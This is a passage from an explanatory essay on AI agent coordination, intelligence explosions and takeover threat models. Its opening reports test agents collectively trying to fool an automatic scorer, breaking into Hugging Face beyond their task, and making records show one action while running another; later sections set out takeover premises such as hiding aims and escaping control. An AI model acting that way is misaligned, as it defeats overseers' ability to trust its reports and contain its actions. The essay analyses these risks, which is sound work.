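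The agents also developed conventions as problems arose. One created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had become too long, and the practice spread. Agents labelled shared resources with an "owner" and used "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The conventions sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a risky plan, received no reply and went ahead.

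### What the agents were trying to do

The agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their flags. Much of the later work on the board aimed to defeat that check. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because agents expected to find information about the scorer there.

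Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
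| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. At least one declined to join for ethical reasons, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part.

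Agents with little budget left also volunteered on the board for experiments that might ruin their own attempts. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it cannot observe on its own how the scorer handles that answer. The volunteers set up their experiments so that the results would reach the other agents afterwards. Most of the experiments failed, but one revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

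Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a group being able to do something that none of its members could. Wijk and colleagues also list several other milestones, including modified versions of the target programs. They think a single agent of similar capability would probably not have reached these, even if it had run for a long time.

### Unplanned coordination without a new intelligence

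The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves without anyone planning it. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, and no person told them to create a board or appoint coordinators. It was also more than a one-off accident, because agents had used the same server to communicate in June and were communicating again by 8 July, two days after OpenAI erased those messages. Wijk and colleagues add that similar improvised boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

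Training may partly explain why the agents were ready to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings. If so, OpenAI had planned for the agents to cooperate in general, but not in this way. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

The case for a new intelligence is much weaker. The agents had their skills before they discovered the board. Since most were copies of one model, the group gained mainly by working in parallel, sharing results and letting some members take risks for the others. These advantages allowed an experiment that no single agent could have completed, but they all served one narrow aim.

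The group did not achieve that aim during the period under investigation. According to Wijk and colleagues, its main assumption, that OpenAI's scorer checked how the agents had obtained their flags, was false. The agents could have submitted the flags they had generated in the first few hours. The mistake spread through the board along with genuine discoveries. The first coordinator, for example, learned of the supposed check from the notes it inherited.

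Nobody has compared the group with a single agent that had the same total computing budget. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they would need more experiments to know how difficult the group's milestones were, or how much of the coordination was useful. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and warn that it may have made the agents' coordination seem more impressive than it was.

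The board did provide a crude form of credit assignment. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to follow it up. Agents that discovered the board after 13 July also began signing messages, so at least one useful habit outlasted the group that started it. But the board did not change the underlying models, so a new agent benefited only if it found the messages and could use them. The board also operated for only a few days, on one kind of task.

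### What can go unnoticed

All three cases became known because they were easy to notice. The flash crash moved a major share index, Moltbook was open to the public, and the agents at OpenAI broke into another company. Coordination that is harder to notice may never be reported.

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) searched market price records from 2006 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond, for extreme movements too fast for people to react to. It found frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and spikes lasting less than 950. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found common patterns in such events across different years and concluded that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can find someone to buy or sell, plays the dominant role. Researchers could find these events because exchanges keep detailed records of every price,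 but no comparable public record exists of what AI agents send to one another across the Internet.

Coordination between agents can continue for weeks before anyone stops it, even inside one company. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' unexpected use of the server to May. Wijk and colleagues write that the security investigation began in July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. A group of agents that used the server less heavily might have gone unnoticed for longer.

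Agents can also alter the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, they made the record show one action while they ran another. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

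People hear mostly about the striking cases, so a list of incidents cannot show how common such coordination is. The 1,200 agents on the main board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. These cases may make spontaneous cooperation seem more typical than it is, while harmless or successful cooperation gets too little attention.

A gradual rise in collective ability would be even harder to detect, because there might be no incident to investigate. Suppose agents from many companies became slightly better each month at finding suitable partners. Customers would see more tasks completed but could easily attribute this to better individual models. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to regularly repeat the equal-budget comparison with the best single agent.

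Investigators would also need unusually good access. According to The Decoder, METR considers a thorough investigation of agents' misbehaviour to require, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and search their training data. In the Hugging Face case, one company held most of this material and chose to share some of it. In a network of agents from many companies, each company would hold only part of the record.

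## Whether one system could pull far ahead of the others

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, but the models they ran on stayed the same. The takeover claim starts from AI systems that do the research to build their own successors. If that research speeds up enough, a developer with a slight lead might get too far ahead for any rival to catch up.

### The argument for a runaway leader

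The case for one system pulling far ahead starts with Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. He left open how fast the machines would improve and whether the first would pull ahead of the second.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the research, the effort grows only as fast as developers can hire staff and buy computers. Past what he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

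Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the difficulty would not rise that quickly. His main evidence was that our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, a short time for natural selection, and the resulting species could land on the Moon. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Similarly, a small gain in an AI system's research ability could make its self-improvement accelerate instead of dying out.

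The whole argument has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers.
2. A developer runs a vast number of copies on chips it already owns.
3. The copies produce better systems, which do research faster and better, so progress accelerates.
4. A rival a few months behind is still at an earlier and slower stage, so it falls further behind in ability even if it stays the same number of months behind.

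In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies of an AI system could do research at once on OpenAI's chips. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that the chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. The copies could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

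### A model of accelerating growth

Many models of this process come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here A is the ability of the AI systems, dA/dt is how fast that ability is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly the rate of progress depends on present ability. When A doubles, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5.

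With A = 1 at the start and k = 1, the equation has these solutions:

| Time | r = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)<sup>2</sup> | r = 1: A = e<sup>t</sup> | r = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/2)<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

In the first case, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the second, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. In the third, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many happen by time 2. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, though the word has many other meanings in writing about AI.

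A is hard to define because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Many recent models instead use the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) remarks that such models describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence, since they count how many AI researchers a developer can run but not how clever each one is. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because developers could also work on making the researchers cleverer.

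### Why the curve cannot rise forever

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would struggle to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. Chips have physical limits, and training data lacks information about many subjects. Progress could also stall far below these limits if the first systems have shortcomings they cannot fix in their successors.

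Ord points to a less familiar limit, the generation time, which is the time between one system and the better one it helps build. The equation treats this time as zero. In an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they all fit into four years.

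If no doubling can take less than three months, however, speed doubles only five times in the first four years, a 32-fold increase, and then grows 16-fold each year. That is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth and never becomes infinite. Ord thinks growth in a real explosion might accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a fast exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

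These limits rule out infinite growth but allow progress fast enough to be dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times faster and then gave no further speed-up, developers would make a decade's worth of progress every year.

### What a four-month lead is worth

The United States launched its first satellite just under four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so a four-month lead is realistic in a close race. If a rival follows the same path four months behind, and ability doubles every T months, the leader's ability is 2<sup>4/T</sup> times the rival's.

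To show how large such a factor is, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, provide a useful yardstick. They estimate that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about 1,000 times more effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If A stands for effective compute, the lead converts as follows:

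| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after four months' head start | Share of a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 3% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 10% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 40% |
| 12 days | about 1,000 times | 100% |

The head start is the same in every row, so acceleration alone can turn a small lead into a large one. But even a doubling time of one month, which would be extraordinary, would put a system with a four-month lead less than half a model generation ahead. A lead of several generations would require doublings every few days or a longer head start. The conversion to model generations is rough, since capability might not keep rising with effective compute as it has so far, and the next gain could matter far more than the last.

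### Shared improvements or one system's own

Yudkowsky debated the argument with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from an unremarkable AI to an overwhelmingly powerful one before the rest of the world could respond. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small improvements spread over many organisations. A firm buys its tools from other firms, hires people they trained and copies their methods, so even the best firm grows along with the economy around it. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither gave a single farm or factory control of it.

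Yudkowsky answered that a firm can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might rewrite the parts of itself that do the thinking. He also doubted that projects with different AI designs could easily exchange what their systems had learned. If the most important improvements came from a few deep insights, one project could have them first and keep them to itself.

Later developments support parts of both positions. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier Go programs after days of playing against itself. A simple learning method had replaced centuries of human knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have expected, though only for one game with fixed rules. Language models fit Hanson's account better. Developers train them on the writing of millions of people, using chips from an international supply chain and the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published. Genewein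 and colleagues add that software efficiency has improved largely through many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

However, small improvements may not spread to other companies. If millions of AI systems do research inside one company, they could make thousands of minor discoveries that nobody publishes and no departing employee fully understands. Hanson's objection is strongest while companies keep learning from one another, and automating research could make that harder.

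### Whether weaker systems transform the world first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that the world would change greatly before anyone built a system that could pull far ahead of the others. His reasoning was that before a developer has an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already be so valuable that many organisations would build and use it. The first superintelligence would then have to compete with systems nearly as good, in an economy that already relied on them.

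Christiano's test for this kind of slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth in economic history.

AI could also transform AI research before it transforms most other fields. Chan and colleagues point out that this research is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know their own work in detail. Hospitals, factories and governments will adopt AI more slowly. Systems could therefore improve gradually inside a laboratory with little visible effect on the wider economy, and Christiano's test would not detect the start of the takeoff. Rival laboratories might still be close behind, since they can automate their research too.

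A gradual takeoff is not necessarily safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, and that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that ideas become harder to find as a field matures. He cites economists who found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential increases in computing have brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess.

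Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating that opponent grow exponentially. Ord finds the same problem with measures of AI in general.

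The chip figures are also consistent with an explosion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort brought nearly five doublings of density. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give a similar figure, about five, for the computing power that a dollar buys, although it would be lower if it counted only the thinking and not the equipment. Chips became much harder to improve, but they still improved faster than the effort grew. An explosion depends on whether each doubling of research effort more than doubles the result. If it does, and better software means proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

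The corresponding number for AI software is much closer to one. Chan and colleagues use estimates from three AI subfields, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three extend below one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and consider it about as likely as not that software research alone would keep accelerating once AI did all of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tom Davidson co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

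Chan and colleagues use their central values to calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. In their model, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

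That result calls for some caution. By the third doubling in the model, software becomes twice as good in less time than a large training run can take today, which is three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. Their central values also imply that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. The standard economic model assumes that progress at most doubles, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. One explanation is that computing power grew during the same years and some of its effect was attributed to the researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the returns look too high. They also list reasons why the returns could be higher than estimated, such as improvements after a model's main training, which most estimates omit.

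Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. The evidence is too imprecise to show whether diminishing returns will prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Whether a system can improve without the world

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen objected that a machine redesigning itself in isolation could not find out whether its changes helped it with real problems. It would lack the loop of action and correction that he and Bollen had found missing from the Web of 1996. He expected the acceleration to occur in the whole network of people and machines, which has many more points of contact with the world than any single computer.

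Today's AI systems are less isolated than the machine in this objection. Agents search the Internet, run programs, and work with people. In software research, they can also get much of the feedback they need from computers. For example, an agent can change a training method, run it, and measure whether the resulting model improves. Chan and colleagues see this as a reason to expect fast progress in AI research, but accept that fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

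If Heylighen is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would deliver less. A leading system could be years ahead in writing software but only slightly ahead in developing drugs, because the cells in its experiments would grow no faster than a rival's. Ord makes the related point that even with unlimited computing power, a system trained mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check might not become better than people at everything else.

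### Bottlenecks in computing and experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, and they have a limited number of chips for these experiments. If the AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a hundredth as many. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, the constraint is much looser. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

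Even with unlimited chips, some work has to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement before they can build on it. AI research has the same problem, since each step of a training run uses the result of the previous step. A million AI researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents stopped benefiting from extra members at around seven or fewer, although a research programme divides into separate projects more easily than a single task does.

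Trammell argues that growth models have left out the technology for dividing up research, such as better simulators or software for coordinating agents. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case is most accurate, so Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem.

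Tasks that AI can't do create another bottleneck. If a tenth of the work remains at human speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such tasks need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to them fast enough. In their model, progress in one sector of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years. The result shows how much a little automation outside software can strengthen the feedback. It is weaker as a forecast, because the singularity is a feature of the equations and the real process would hit a limit first.

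Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion is consistent with the evidence, which they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that automation has not yet raised productivity to the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

### Why a fast takeoff can have several winners

If Chan and colleagues' calculation is right and two companies follow the same path four months apart, the first would be about 1.8 times ahead when the second automates its research. Seventeen months after the first company automated its own research, its progress would reach ten times today's pace and it would be about 24 times ahead. But by then the second company would be 13 months into its own explosion, and a 24-fold advantage is a little less than half of a GPT-sized jump.

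In the same model, the infinitely many remaining doublings would all happen within about seven more weeks. The lead would become overwhelming only in those weeks, when the model is least reliable because training times and physical limits would by then be limiting progress. If progress then levelled off, the second company would reach the same level soon after the first.

Bostrom linked the number of winners to the length of the takeoff. If it took hours or days, the first project would probably finish before another began. Over decades, many projects would advance together, and over months or years either outcome would be possible. A 17-month explosion falls in this uncertain range. The outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between rivals, and on what the leader can do before the others catch up.

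Rivals could also progress faster than the leader. A company that starts four months later but moves twice as fast catches up four months after it starts. More chips could make it that fast by letting it run more automated researchers and more experiments. The first developer to automate its research might therefore lose its lead to a richer competitor.

The kind of explosion matters as well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds according to how much of the work AI has to automate:

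| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to make the new chips | about 75% | Also chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
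| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build chip factories | about 90% | A broad range of industries, perhaps including those of China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are the three researchers' judgments, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. By their estimates, a software explosion is the fastest and concentrates power the most, but it is the least likely to keep accelerating. A full-stack explosion is the most likely to keep accelerating, and it involves so many suppliers that one company would find it hard to pull far ahead.

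A rival can catch up faster by copying the leader than by doing its own research. If it steals the leader's model, it gets all of the leader's progress at once, and a published method lets competitors skip the failed experiments that led to it. The leader could keep its best systems for internal use and publish nothing. This would protect its lead but forgo sales revenue that might have paid for its next chips.

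## Whether a leading system could take control of the rest

### Being ahead is not the same as being in charge

A company can own the world's best AI system and still be unable to force its rivals to do anything. To take control, the leader needs a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on everyone else's capabilities as well as its own.

Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take over. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contrasts these with "supercapabilities", which only need to be enormous by present standards. The ability to find a flaw in any bank's software would be a superpower today, but only a supercapability if the banks had equally good systems that found and repaired the flaws first.

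It also matters who owns the copies of an AI system. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that all the copies of one system could together be more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage. Different companies, governments and individuals might direct the copies for their own purposes, as usually happens with a new technology.

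In a contribution to the same notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would have the equivalent of only $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of world output. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same level. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about a small, secret team than about a giant company.

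Another member of the reading group objected that a takeover does not require half the world economy. Control of the major armies might be enough, and an AI system could steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in a conflict with a completely unprepared world, but expected the world to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that preparation has been patchy, at least in computer security.

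The group also discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. European diseases and many local allies helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, replied that an AI system could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the war ended.

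### The premises of a takeover

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, reduces the takeover argument to three premises. A superintelligence would be able to bring the Earth's resources under its control, its intelligence would not determine its goals, and almost any goal would lead it to acquire resources. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, add premises about how companies build AI. They conclude, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Together, the two books make a case with six premises:

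1. One system gets so far ahead that no rival or group of rivals can match it.
2. The system's goals differ from those its developers wanted. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system of any intelligence can have more or less any goal, so cleverness does not guarantee kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers train AI systems without being able to specify what the systems will end up wanting.
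3. The system seeks power, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence".
4. The system hides its aims until people can no longer stop it.
5. It can turn its intelligence into control of the physical world.
6. It uses its advantage to rule and does not settle for a share of power.

*Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on Bostrom's next chapter, describes how a leading system might take control. After an intelligence explosion, the system makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes from human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. It would not have to start with all six superpowers (strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence), because a system that was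 good enough at AI research could develop the others.

The premise about concealment explains why Yudkowsky and Soares find ordinary testing inadequate. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they worry that engineers usually succeed by trying, failing and trying again, while a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again. They do not think it is impossible to give an AI system the right goals. Developers can also learn from mistakes in weaker systems, but how much this helps depends on whether the lessons still apply to a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it.

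Bostrom supports the last premise by asking why the United States did not conquer the world in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the constraints on people would not restrain an AI system. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it would hurt them much more than doubling it would help. A system whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would give the gain and the loss equal weight, so it would take the bet at slightly better than even odds.

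This reasoning applies only to goals without a limit. A system whose goal was to run one factory well would gain little from controlling the planet, and a system trained on human behaviour might have learned some human caution. The historical example is also uncertain, because the United States may not have had a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

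Critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in their book hard to assess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, object that the book relies on parables instead of stating its premises clearly and providing evidence. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, identifies three explicit premises and two equally important implicit ones. The Sable story can show only that the premises are consistent with each other, not that any of them is true.

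The story also treats Sable as a single mind with a human-like long-term memory. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why a later retelling made Sable more like a scaled-up version of a current language model, running as many separate copies. The change makes the technology more familiar but adds the assumption that the copies will stick to a common plan.

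### From intelligence to physical power

Milton Mueller, a scholar of Internet governance, argued in 2025 that intelligence does not give an AI system unlimited physical power. The system needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people currently provide all of them. A perfect design for a robot army is useless without mines, factories and time to build the robots. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's claim that a small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance. Much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and elephants do not dominate mice despite having much bigger brains.

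An AI system could get round some of these limits by paying people to do its physical work, or by persuading or deceiving them into doing it. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo accepts that physical infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AGI existed inside data centres, but he forecasts that a rapid economic transformation would overcome it. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments help by setting up special zones for robot factories, because each fears falling behind the other, so the AI systems don't have to seize the factories.

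Mueller's objection is also a stronger argument against lasting rule than against destruction. An AI system would have to keep power stations and chip factories running indefinitely to rule the world, but it might need only one successful attack, such as an engineered disease, to kill most people, even if the resulting collapse also destroyed the AI. An AI destroyed this way would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

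In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise how slowly new technology spreads. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and reorganising work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around a central steam engine. Hospitals, courts and power companies have even more reason to move slowly, since their mistakes can kill people or ruin lives.

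Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can limit a system's power without matching its intelligence. A hospital could let an AI system recommend doses, for example, while a simple program with a fixed maximum controls the pump. Other measures include restricting what a system can access, monitoring its actions and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising and controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

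These are good reasons to doubt that a breakthrough in one laboratory would quickly give its AI control over hospitals or armies. But slow adoption doesn't restrain systems that act without permission, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Control measures also take time and money, so a company that is falling behind its competitors has an incentive to loosen them. Tomašev and colleagues expect adoption to start slowly, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit, but they warn that shared standards could make agents so easy to connect that adoption outpaces the safety measures.

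### Services in place of a single agent

Drexler questions the assumption in most takeover stories that advanced AI will be an agent with broad goals of its own. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), developers automate the tasks of AI research one at a time, such as searching for better network designs or testing new components. Research then speeds up much as Good predicted, but no system has to rewrite itself. The improvement takes place in tools and methods that many organisations use.

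Those tools produce AI services, including some that develop new services. If a customer wants something no existing service provides, a development service can build one that does. With enough services, the collection could do anything an AGI could do, so Drexler considers it general intelligence, although no single component has to be general.

Translation is his main example. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is to turn one text into another and then stop. Training it for quality and efficiency doesn't reward it for spending effort on anything else, including gaining influence over the texts it will receive next week. The translator also doesn't need the ability to develop AI. Its developers can train a fixed version, test it thoroughly and replace it later.

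If Drexler is right, superintelligent services will, or at least could, exist before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. The agent would then face a world with superhuman defences. Drexler suggests preparing these defences by having some AI systems design attacks while others, with far greater resources, design ways to stop them. He notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. But his example, seL4, is a small core on which larger systems can run, and most software has no such proof.

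Tomašev and colleagues add an economic argument. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a general model answers a customer's question for 10 cents and a small specialised model does it almost as well for a tenth of a cent. Ten million answers would cost $1 million with the general model and $10,000 with the specialised one. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might remain slightly cheaper even if the best models became much less expensive.

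They also argue that useful knowledge is dispersed. Staff at a hospital in Nairobi and a shipyard in Busan know things about their needs that no developer in California knows. In a market, each organization can pay for an agent that suits it, and suppliers can learn from prices which agents are worth building. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of many agents, and no central system would serve people's needs as well.

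Some developments since 2019 fit this picture poorly. Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Developers have since built broadly capable language models and adapted them to particular jobs, so thousands of specialised services can run on a few general models. The economic argument is good evidence that customers will use many products, but it doesn't show how many independent systems or owners will be behind them.

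Markets may reward general agents too. A customer who buys ten specialised services has to combine their results, and an agent that can manage the whole project saves that work. Some owners will want an agent that makes as much money as it can by any available means. Drexler acknowledges that people may build such agents and that these agents present especially difficult problems. He also expects somebody to build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, partly because superintelligent services would make one easier to build.

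One of Drexler's own examples shows how a market for services could produce a dominant supplier. A company with a large fleet of self-driving cars can collect experience from millions of miles of driving a day and use it to improve every car. Better cars attract more customers, whose journeys provide more experience, and a smaller competitor finds it increasingly hard to catch up. Drexler also accepts that if AI research accelerated steeply, proprietary tools could open wide gaps between organisations and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one of them. A single ruler is less likely by default under his model, but still possible.

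### Coalitions against the leader

A leading system may still be weaker than all its rivals together. If it has 40% of the world's AI capacity and three rivals have 20% each, the rivals can outmatch it by combining. Drexler argues that it would be hard to try to take control of the world, even secretly, without provoking powerful actors to strike first.

For this to work, the rivals have to recognise the threat, trust one another and act in time. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects governments that foresee an intelligence explosion to want to monitor or take over leading projects. But he also thinks that a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to find, and that officials might overlook a visible one because companies and academics had dismissed the danger. A rival could also steal the leader's model, and Kokotajlo considers it quite plausible that China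 would do this to a leading American company.

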